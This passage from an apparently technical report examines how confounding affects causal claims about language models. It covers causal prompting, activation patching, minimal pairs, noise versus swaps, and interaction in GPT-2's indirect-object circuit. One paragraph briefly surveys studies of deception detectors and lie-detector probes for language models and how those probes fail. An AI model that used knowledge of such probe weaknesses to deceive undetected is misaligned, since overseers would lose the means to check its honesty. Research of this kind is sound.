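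An answer can be wrong even when the question has a large causal effect on it. Suppose a model is asked for the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the model always answers 10 cents, the question has a very strong effect on the answer, but the correct price is 5 cents.

### What the accuracy gains measure

If the causal reading fails, the gains may come from the second stage of Causal Prompting, which gives the model another chance to correct its reasoning and shows it examples of similar mistakes with their corrections. Zhang and colleagues report that their method still beats self-consistency when both use the same amount of computation, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. But the prompts for self-consistency included only ordinary worked examples, without the corrected mistakes.

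Their ablations support this explanation. Choosing the examples at random follows the formula more closely, since the formula averages over prompts as they occur in the population. With Llama 3, random examples lowered accuracy on the algebra problems from 62.8% to 53.0%, below the 56.6% that self-consistency achieved. On GSM8K, they lowered it only from 88.0% to 86.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also apply the second stage selectively, depending on how strongly the first answers agree. They report each result at the agreement cutoff that worked best for that model and dataset. Using the second stage on every question sharply reduced Llama 3's accuracy on the language-understanding tasks. They explain that showing a model wrong and correct reasoning with opposite labels can make it change a correct answer.

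The gain also varies a lot between studies. All three tested GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several documents. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Study | Self-consistency | Causal Prompting | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 41.6 | 58.2 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 51.0 | 51.1 | 53.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 54.7 | 57.1 | 61.3 |

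Causal Prompting's advantage over self-consistency is 16.6 points in the original study, but 0.1 and 2.3 in the others. Differences in prompts, test questions and answer formatting may account for much of this gap. With a single chain of thought, GPT-3.5 scored 11.7% in the original study and 43.9% in the second.

Some of the 2026 results also look unreliable. Li and colleagues report 30.8% for self-consistency on GSM8K with Llama 3.1, while Zhang and colleagues found 82.4% with Llama 3. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several steps, Li and colleagues' method scores 77.0% on exact match but 67.2% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. An exact match earns full credit on both measures, so the exact-match score can't be higher than F1 if both cover the same answers.

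These methods can improve accuracy, at least for the small or older models in the studies, but the improvement doesn't show that they removed confounding. To measure directly how much of a question's effect passes through the written reasoning, a researcher can keep the question and substitute reasoning that the model wrote for a contrast question, which is noising with text in place of activations.

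### A reply as the mediator

The front-door criterion looks most plausible when the outcome is something a person does after reading a model's reply. The whole model is then between the prompt and the outcome, and its sampled reply is the mediator. The following case is a thought experiment based on the three conditions.

Suppose a health app has two buttons, "Is this serious?" and "How can I treat this at home?". Each sends a fixed prompt to a language model, and the app records whether the reply advises seeing a doctor. The outcome is whether the user sees a doctor within a week. Worried users are more likely to press the first button and also more likely to see a doctor regardless of the reply, and the app doesn't record worry.

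```
button → reply → doctor's visit
button ← worry → doctor's visit
```

The model sees only the fixed prompt, so worry can influence the reply only through the choice of button, which satisfies the second condition. For the same reason, comparing users who pressed the same button removes the confounding between reply and visit, as the third condition requires. Full mediation holds if pressing the button affects the visit only through the advice in the reply. Random sampling provides overlap if both prompts sometimes produce each kind of advice.

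Suppose half the users are worried. Of these, 80% press "serious", compared with 20% of the others. The model advises seeing a doctor in 70% of its replies to "serious" and 30% of its replies to "home". Among worried users, 60% see a doctor if the reply advises it and 40% if it doesn't. Among the other users, the figures are 30% and 10%.

| Button | Reply advises a doctor | Reply doesn't | All users of the button |
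|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 54% see a doctor | 34% | 48% |
| Home | 36% see a doctor | 16% | 22% |

The raw difference between the buttons is 26 points. Each button has half the users, so the front-door formula gives

```
P(visit | do(advice))    = 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 36% = 45%
P(visit | do(no advice)) = 0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 16% = 25%

P(visit | do(serious))   = 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 25% = 39%
P(visit | do(home))      = 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 25% = 31%
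```

The true effect is 8 points, and the formula recovers it without any record of which users were worried. The formula is useful here because a researcher can rerun the model but cannot repeat the user's week. The researcher can also sample as many replies to each prompt as needed to estimate the 70% and 30%.

This design would fail if the model could read earlier conversations, because a user's worry may then influence the reply other than through the button. The same problem arises if the operator changes the model or its hidden instructions based on the user's account. Recording everything the model reads would restore the second and third conditions, but almost every user would then have a unique prompt, leaving few comparable users with different replies. Users could also undermine the design by requesting new replies until they get one they like.

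The prompt may also affect people directly. Someone who types out their symptoms may decide to see a doctor before the reply appears, and even reading the word "serious" on a button could alarm someone. The formula would then measure only the effect that passes through the reply, as Fulcher and colleagues showed. The reply's tone also matters if it differs between the buttons and influences users, because the app records only the advice.

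Longer conversations are a problem whichever mediator the researcher chooses. If the mediator is the whole conversation, worry influences it through the user's later messages. If it is only the first reply, the original prompt can still affect later replies without going through the mediator.

Overlap may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. A developer may train a model to recommend a doctor whenever someone asks whether a symptom is serious. If the model does so in 99.9% of replies, only one in a thousand users who press that button gets a reply without the advice, and half of the estimated outcome without advice depends on those few users.

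## How studies of model internals have handled confounding

In the health app, the confounder was the user's worry, which was not in the model's input. Researchers who study hidden layers face two other sources of confounding. The first is earlier activations, which influence both the component under study and the output. The second is correlation in ordinary text, where the property under study tends to occur with other properties, such as a particular topic, longer sentences or rarer words. Overwriting the component removes the first source of confounding but not the second.

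### Earlier activations

An activation can predict the output without affecting it, as in the refusal example. Experimenters can detect this by overwriting the activation, but not by using a probe. They don't need to know what the earlier activations encode, whereas statistical adjustment would require them to measure every common cause.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that a country can be read from the activations at two token positions in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, but that the model uses it at only one of them. The prompts ask for the capital of the country where a given city lies, and the model answers without writing the country's name. At the last token, the country can be read from the activations from layer 12 on with 92% to 100% accuracy. But replacing the whole activation there with one from a prompt about another country did not change the answer. (This can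 only be true before the final layer, because the last activation at that position determines the next token.) At an earlier token, replacing just the directions that encode the country changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing random directions.

### Correlated content in the prompt

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) shows how large this second source of confounding can be. The study tests whether sentence embeddings, vectors that summarize whole sentences, record how many separate propositions a sentence contains. Token count alone has a correlation of 0.81 with the reference annotation, higher than two of the three probes. With length held fixed, the token count's correlation is indistinguishable from zero, while the probes keep correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. All three probes had therefore found something besides length, which the raw correlations did not show.

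Other probes do worse on such tests. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on deceptive AI, found that existing deception detectors often raised false alarms on prompts that contain falsehoods but no deceit, such as sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a line, or a model playing a medieval peasant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes and finds that they differ most in their training data. If every lie in the training set is also a false statement in a certain style, a probe can learn the style. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise finds that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

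Patching has the same weakness. In the earlier example, 80% of polite messages and 20% of rude ones are long, and the model gives long answers to long messages whatever their tone. One activation encodes only length. Suppose a researcher pairs each polite message with a random rude one and copies this activation from the rude run into the polite run. The share of long answers falls from 80% to 20%, so the NIE is 60 points. Each run is correct, and 60 points is the average effect of that activation for those pairs of prompts, but the effect comes from differences in the prompts' length, not their tone.

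Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refused a request because it represented the request as toxic or because the request mentioned a particular demographic group. Patching can't separate the two if the toxic prompts mention such groups and the contrast prompts don't.

Merin encountered confounding in arithmetic prompts that define b as the sum or difference of two digits, and then a as a third number plus or minus b. Replacing the directions that encode b changed the b that the model later wrote in 30% of pairs, and the final answer in 28% to 35%. Most of this effect came from a copy of a digit from the question, which those directions also carried. When Merin removed the copy from the patch, the figures fell to 2% for b and 1% to 3% for the final answer. The original changes were therefore not good evidence that the model had already worked out b.

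### Minimal pairs

The adjustment formula from the job-training example applies here too, with the property under study as the treatment and the rest of the prompt as the confounder, replacing motivation. But it fails in natural text for lack of overlap, because hardly any message exists in both a polite and a rude version. An experimenter can write the missing version to create a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the property under study. Averaging the differences within pairs adjusts exactly for the rest of the prompt. In the message example, both versions are the same length, so patching the length activation changes nothing and the NIE is zero.

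*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) uses minimal pairs to study how models, mainly GPT-2, make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The mother behind the cars", a model should prefer "approves" to "approve". The treatment changes only "mother" to "mothers", which makes "approve" the correct verb.

The outcome is the probability of the verb that is wrong for the original subject divided by the probability of the verb that is right for it. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio when the subject changes. If a model prefers the correct verb 40 to 1 with both subjects, the ratio rises from 1/40 to 40, and the total effect is 40 / (1/40) − 1 = 1,599.

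Finlayson and colleagues generated 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures from templates, rather than taking sentences from a corpus. Some nouns and verbs often appear together in training text, so a model could produce the right verb from a memorized combination. Combining nouns and verbs at random removes that correlation from the prompts.

When the verb came directly after the subject, the total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. They were near zero for models with random weights. An adverb between subject and verb increased the effect, and a phrase containing another noun reduced it. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects, although they did in most of the gender-bias results from Vig's team.

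For the indirect effects, Finlayson and colleagues kept the original prompt and set one neuron at a time to its value from the swapped prompt. With the swapped prompt as *a*, this is a PIE divided by the baseline ratio. They then compared the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects grew towards the last layers. When even a single adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet, which sees many word orders during training, showed only one.

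Earlier work did not produce consistent, interpretable results for attention heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used causal methods to look for shared mechanisms at that level.

The sentences in a minimal pair can differ in more than the feature being tested. Changing "mother" to "mothers" changes the word's spelling and frequency as well as its grammatical number, and averaging over nouns won't remove a difference that all plurals share. The outcome measure offers some protection, since a neuron that responded only to a word's rarity would show an effect only if it also raised the probability of "approve" relative to "approves". The direction of the swap still matters, because GPT-2 favored the correct verb more strongly with plural subjects than with singular ones in every structure.

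Word frequency can affect a model's accuracy even when the grammar is identical. The benchmark FreqBLiMP contains sentences such as "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals", alongside ordinary ones with the same structure. Models are less accurate on the sentences with rare words, but rare words also split into more tokens, so length could explain the difference. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that among sentences with the same number of tokens, accuracy was still an average of 2.7 points lower on those with rare words. Because the sentences were matched for length only after they were written, this comparison kept only 20.7% of the pairs.

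Researchers can also easily change too much between paired prompts. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, recommend linguistic analysis of the prompts to isolate the intended effect from possible confounders. But in their own example, about perceptions of leadership, the first prompt describes a leader who "commanded his team with firmness" and imposed strict policies, while the second describes one who guided "their team with understanding" through flexible policies. The pronoun, the tone and the policies all change, so a patching experiment on the pair could find components that respond to any of them.

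Minimal pairs can improve probes too. Merin made ten copies of each arithmetic question that differed only in the last digit of one number, then subtracted the ten copies' average activation from each copy's activation, so whatever remained must have come from that digit. At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on these differences identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three models and 92% to 97% in a fourth. An ordinary probe trained on several dozen questions was 12% to 27% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Even with 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a piece of information.

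A successful probe can also mislead, because one that seems to read a computed sum may be reading the two numbers instead. Every token Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, even a color word in an irrelevant sentence. Merin therefore also compared pairs of problems that differ only in the operation, a + b and a − b. An activation should change with the operation if it holds the result, but not if it holds only copies of a and b.

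### Noise in place of a second prompt

Some experimenters corrupt the prompt instead of writing a second one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a version of this called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restored one clean activation at a time to see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, as this report uses the term, so it measures a PIE.

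Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points at layer 15. At the same token, restoring the output of the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention output recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

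The noise is random, like the lottery in the job-training example, so nothing else in the prompt can confound it. But it destroys all the information about the subject, including which building it is, that it is a building, and even that the words form a name. An MLP block that registers only "this is a landmark" may therefore get credit along with one that registers "this is in Seattle". Swapping the Space Needle for another landmark would keep "this is a landmark" true in both prompts.

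Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts whose subjects could replace each other, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL in groups of five layers produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. It was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, depending on the number of layers in a group.

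They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Adding noise and swapping names led them to different sets of important heads. One group of heads, the name movers, attends from the end of the sentence to the right name and copies it. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the second "John" was swapped for "Mary", the heads still attended to the right name, which was now "John". Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

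Restoring the heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the difference between the two names' logits after a swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean value), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly breaks the mechanism by putting the model in states that never occurred in training. They recommend using noise instead of swaps only when no suitable replacement exists.

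Part of the gap could also arise because the two methods measure different effects, since noise removes the subject entirely while a swap only changes which subject it is. Zhang and Nanda do not say that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a larger model, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did.

The results also depended on which token was swapped. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers, but changing the names where they first appear revealed all three with almost every technique. The choice of outcome measure can also exclude unwanted effects. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. It would affect the probability of "Mary" but not the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", so using that difference as the outcome excludes the head's effect.

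Recent studies still use swaps, often with closer matching. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first version, the code agrees with its comments and names. The second makes a small change that renders a comment or name misleading, for instance from "even" to "odd". The third changes the code instead, for instance from 0 to 1. All four models split the changed parts into as many tokens as the originals, so the later positions line up for patching.

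Each program serves as its own comparison, so differences in difficulty cancel out. In the early layers, the patches that shifted the predicted output were at the changed words. In the middle layers they were at a few tokens between those words and the end of the prompt, and in the late layers they were at the end of the prompt. But Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only pairs that produced a conflict in at least one of the four models, so the rate at which models followed misleading comments doesn't generalize to ordinary code.

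Some researchers use several contrasts to separate properties. The symbol and content swaps in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, for example, distinguish components that handle the letter of a multiple-choice answer from those that handle what the letter stands for. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares prompts that teach a task by example, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small", with prompts in which the relation between the words is disrupted. It also measures whether a head represents the same concept similarly in different input formats. A head can have a large effect in one format without representing "opposite" in general.

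### Adjusting for topic after the fact

Papers on model internals seldom state the assumptions behind their contrasts. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, examined ten studies and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. They report the same for 30 more, but the people who assessed those worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not show whether a paper had such a section. Lin and Liu's own list for activation patching covers pathways that the patch misses, dormant circuits that it might activate, and the choice of output measure, but not correlated content in the prompts.

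Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, start from exactly that problem. They want to find the MLP blocks responsible for toxic output. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a search might find blocks that respond to politics instead. Their causal graph makes topic a confounder:

```
topic  → prompt → MLP activation → toxicity
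prompt → toxicity
topic  → toxicity
```

They do not overwrite any activations. They record them during ordinary runs and estimate the indirect effect by giving each response a weight. If q is the prompt that produced the response, q' another prompt, n the activation and x the topic, Bayes' rule turns their weight into

```
weight = P(n | q', x) / P(n | q, x)  ×  P(q) / P(q | x)
```

The first fraction gives more weight to responses whose activation resembles one that q' would produce, so that a response to q can stand in for the unobserved Y(q, M(q')). This is the mediation formula written as weights. The second fraction adjusts for topic. Suppose two topics are equally common, and 80% of politics prompts but only 20% of sports prompts are hostile. A hostile politics prompt gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a calm one 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. After weighting, half of the prompts in each topic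 are hostile.

When long vectors replace "hostile" and "calm", such weights can become very large for a few prompts. Fotouhi and colleagues therefore use entropy balancing to find the most even weights that remove the correlation between prompt and topic. They also cap the most extreme 5% of estimates at each end.

One study tested two small models, Bloomz (1.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini, on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for eliciting toxic text. GPT-4 labeled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The language model RoBERTa turned each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into three topics.

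| Model | MLP blocks measured | Toxic, topic 1 | Toxic, topic 2 | Toxic, topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz | 25 | 8.7% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 33 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

When they adjusted for topic, the estimated indirect effects varied less across MLP blocks, especially for Bloomz. They concluded that more blocks are responsible for toxic output than the unadjusted estimates suggest. They called the experiments preliminary and planned to check the result by masking the blocks they had identified.

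The arrow from topic to toxicity is the doubtful part of the graph, because with fixed weights the response depends only on the prompt and random sampling. Once the full prompt is given, topic has no separate route to the output and can't confound anything.

The confounding arises when an embedding replaces the prompt. An embedding might record that a message is an angry complaint, but not whether it is about a politician or a refrigerator. The missing words still affect the response, and they correlate with topic, creating the path topic → missing words → toxicity. Adjusting for topic can remove part of this confounding, but three topic clusters are a crude substitute for the missing words. Toxicity also differs between the clusters by at most 2.1 points for Bloomz and 1.1 for Phi-3-mini.

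Fotouhi and colleagues note that the prompt determines the activation, which may violate the overlap assumption and make the weights extreme. With the full prompt and the exact activation, the first fraction in the weight would be 0 / 1 whenever the two prompts produce different activations, so no response could substitute for any other. To address this, they compress both the embeddings and the activations to 25 numbers, which makes different prompts more likely to produce similar activations.

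Compressing to fewer numbers improves overlap but leaves more confounding, because the discarded information can still influence the output. Gui and Veitch faced the same trade-off with polite emails and kept the information that best predicted the outcome. Fotouhi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not they are related to toxicity.

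Because nobody overwrites the activations, earlier ones can also confound the estimates. If an early MLP block detects an insult and ten later blocks respond to it without influencing the reply, all ten will still correlate with toxic output. Controlling for topic or a compressed embedding would not fully remove that correlation. Toxicity would then appear to come from many blocks even if only one produced it.

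Averaging is a further problem because Fotouhi and colleagues' definition includes, for each pair of prompts, the signed effects of moving the activation in both directions. These effects cancel unless the component interacts with the bypass. In the toy model Y = M + B + MB, noising changes the output by −2 and denoising changes it by +1, so the average is −0.5, or minus half the interaction effect. If the output were M + B, the average would be zero however much M contributed. A block that carried the whole effect would also score zero, so the curves are a poor guide to where toxicity is located, with or without the adjustment.

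In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat topic, meaning and style as a shared cause of the outputs of all attention heads. They summarize those outputs in 32 numbers using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data. They then hold the summary fixed and estimate the probability that each head is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Steering the selected heads reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than competing methods. They support their choice of heads by masking them, but do not claim full causal identification.

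The summary partly depends on the head they are scoring, so holding it fixed may remove some of that head's own effect. They also write that an exact calculation would need unobservable counterfactuals, but for the model's own output, overwriting the head and rerunning the prompt would provide them. Their dataset already contains toxic and non-toxic paraphrases of the same sentences, written by another language model. Patching between the two versions would hold the topic roughly constant without estimating it.

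### What the model learned and what the probe learned

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe is itself a trained model. A powerful probe could take simple information from the activations and compute the rest itself. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses mediation analysis to separate the probe's contribution from the language model's. Its causal graph describes the training process, and the mediator is the whole trained model.

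Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million short programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid, with commands such as "move" and "turn right". The training text showed the grid only before and after each program. They then trained probes to read the robot's position and direction, and whether it faces a rock, at the steps in between.

The rules of this small world affect the probe's accuracy by three routes. They shape the text that trains the language model, the labels that train the probe, and the labels that test it. Only the first route says anything about the language model. Write W for the true rules, W' for an alternative set, and acc(W, W') for the accuracy when the model learned from W while the probe's training and test labels follow W'. The effect through the language model is then

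acc(W, W) − acc(W', W)

This is an NIE. The labels stay as they are, and only the mediator changes, from a model trained under W to one trained under W'. Measuring it directly would mean training a second language model, which is expensive. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing alternative rules for which

```
acc(W', W') ≥ acc(W, W)
acc(W, W')  ≥ acc(W', W)
```

The second condition gives

acc(W, W) − acc(W', W) ≥ acc(W, W) − acc(W, W')

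Both terms on the right use the original language model, so training a second probe is enough. If the right side is positive, so is the NIE. The first condition guarantees the same with W and W' exchanged.

The alternative rules permute the commands, so that "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. Both sets of rules are equally hard to learn. If the activations contained only the list of commands, a probe should do equally well with either set. If it does better with the true rules, the difference must come from what the language model learned.

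The true rules had an advantage with every type of probe, but raw accuracy was a poor measure of its size. The table compares states after 6 to 10 commands, which appeared in the training text as final states, with states after fewer or more commands, which never appeared there.

| States | Probe | Raw accuracy | Advantage of the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in training | one hidden layer | about 48% | about 12 points |
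| Shown in training | two hidden layers | about 51% | about 15 points |
| Never shown | one hidden layer | about 52% | about 4 points |
| Never shown | two hidden layers | about 58% | about 7 points |

The probes were more accurate on states that never appeared in the training text, but the language model contributed less there. A researcher who looked only at raw accuracy would have concluded that the model contributed more.

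The choice of alternative rules also affects the result. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only "turn left" and "turn right", the advantage dropped to about zero. They explain that this exchange mostly mirrors the robot's path, so the labels stay nearly the same. They do not count the zero as evidence that the model learned nothing, because a zero can also mean that the alternative was too similar.

A positive result shows that the language model learned something about the intermediate states, but not that it uses this information to write a program. Merin's unused country name is an example of the difference. The method also requires knowing what the training text would have looked like under other rules. That is possible for a grid world, but Jin and Rinard point out that nobody can say what English would be like if "dog" were an adverb.

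For ordinary language, a researcher can compare a probe with matched controls instead. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests when categories of words become readable in Pythia-160M, a small open model, at 32 points during its training. One control predicts the category only from surface features of the token, including its frequency, its length and whether it begins with a space. Another replaces the words in the category with random words that match them on those features, and a third shuffles the labels among matching words. These controls can rule out only the surface features they account for, so a probe that outperforms all three may still depend on some other property that the words share.

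## Bypass routes and interaction between components

Even with a perfectly matched pair of prompts, a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing, because later layers combine everything in the residual stream, mostly nonlinearly. For example, a head that marks a name as repeated matters only if some later head uses the mark.

In the toy model Y = M + B + MB, noising M had an effect of 2 and denoising it had an effect of 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study this gap in real transformers. They write it in terms of the four possible runs:

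INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

This expression is NIE − PIE written out, and for the toy model it gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The total effect is the PIE plus the pure direct effect plus INT, or 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in the toy model. INT is positive when the rest of the clean run amplifies the component's effect, and negative when it makes the component partly redundant.

The same paper shows what determines the size of INT. Let δ_M be the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the difference in everything else that reaches the residual stream at that point, and Ψ the function that turns the stream into the output. Then

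```
INT   = δ_M · H · δ_B
|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ between the four runs)
```

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the states between the four runs. To see why, imagine sliding the component's output from its contrast value to its clean value. With the bypass at its contrast value, the slide changes the output by the PIE, and with the bypass at its clean value, by the NIE. These can differ only if moving the bypass changes the slope of the output along the slide, which is what the second derivatives measure. In the toy model, the second derivative with respect to M and B is 1 and both differences are 1, so INT = 1 × 1 × 1.

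Interaction therefore shrinks faster than the effects as the two prompts become more alike. If M and B rose only from 0 to 0.1, the NIE would be 0.11 and the PIE 0.10, so interaction would make up 9% of the NIE instead of half. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if their effects on the output add.

The effects of components often add in Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from hand-written code and used to test interpretability methods. Of 129 such models, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component and pair of inputs. A method that does well on these models may therefore still fail on a trained language model.

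### The indirect-object circuit

Most of the evidence about interaction comes from one task in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and Zhang and Nanda later used it to compare noise with swaps. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and that name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other's. For the contrast prompts, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice.

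They introduced a technique called path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and nothing else. To measure how a head influences a later component, the receiver, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt with the sending head's output from the contrast prompt, while holding every other head at its clean value. Record what arrives at the receiver.
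3. Run the clean prompt again, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it recompute.

Working backwards from the output, they found that 26 of the model's 144 heads form a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for a behavior. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. The induction heads use the output of two previous-token heads, which copy information about each word to the position after it. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the three name movers attend less to "John" and so copy "Mary". Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

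Wang and colleagues found the last eight heads by accident. To check for name movers they had missed, they knocked out all three known name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over the contrast prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over their function. The researchers gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest effect after the knockout. Testing only the intact model, one head at a time, could have missed several of them.

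The model kept 87% of its logit difference when everything outside the circuit was knocked out. Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to react alike when the same heads are knocked out of both. They reacted alike for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers. But in the worst cases found by search, the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, so heads outside the circuit can matter a great deal once some of those inside it are gone.

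Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, since training with random parts switched off favors networks with backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Their prompts ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, calculated by passing the layer's output straight to the unembedding matrix. The second was the drop in that logit when the layer's output was replaced with its output on another prompt. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement also removes the original output from the input to later layers, but it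 was smaller for most layers and prompts.

In the detailed examples from McGrath and colleagues, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier layer was replaced. Some MLP layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. They call this self-repair and named it after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The repair is usually partial, and replacing a layer still lowered the logit on average.

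### Effects of single heads

Self-repair suggests that noising will underrate some heads, and the four runs can be used to measure by how much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the NIE and the PIE of every head for several tasks and compared the two rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means that noising and denoising put the heads in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

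| Task | Contrast prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | subject changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | the two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | from the study by Vig's team | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

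The order broadly fits the curvature bound, since the rankings agree best when the prompts are most alike. The bound also helps explain why Vig's team found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, since their treatment changed only one pronoun in those sentences. The rank correlation of 0.603 for gender bias looks low beside that result, partly because it gives every head equal weight, including the many with effects near zero, whose order a tiny interaction can change. Vig's team also patched only the heads' attention weights, not their whole output.

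The gap can be very large for individual heads. The next table shows six heads from the circuit, with values in logits, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
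| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads. Inserting its clean output into the contrast run raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 2.575. Noising the head, which removes that output from the clean run, lowers the difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. Noising head 9.6, another name mover, slightly improves the model's performance on the task, so ranking heads by noising alone would put 9.6 third from the bottom.

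Denoising has the opposite weakness and can miss heads that noising finds. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high. These heads help the name movers choose between two names. The contrast prompt usually contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so changing where the name movers attend within it can hardly change the difference between those two logits.

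Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. Swapping the two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the repeated name is still the second one in the sentence. The induction heads mainly signal that name's position, so they carry nearly the same information on both prompts and patching them has little effect. All four induction heads fall out of the top 26 in the NIE ranking, including head 5.5, which came second with the unrelated names. A small INT therefore means that noising and denoising give similar results for this contrast, but the contrast can still miss heads the task needs.

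The PIE also varied widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average.

### Effects of groups of heads

Researchers usually measure heads one at a time and then make claims about a set of them. For two heads C and D, the effect of noising both is

NIE(C) + NIE(D) + xINT(C, D)

where xINT is the cross-interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum. Larger sets add a term for every further combination of heads.

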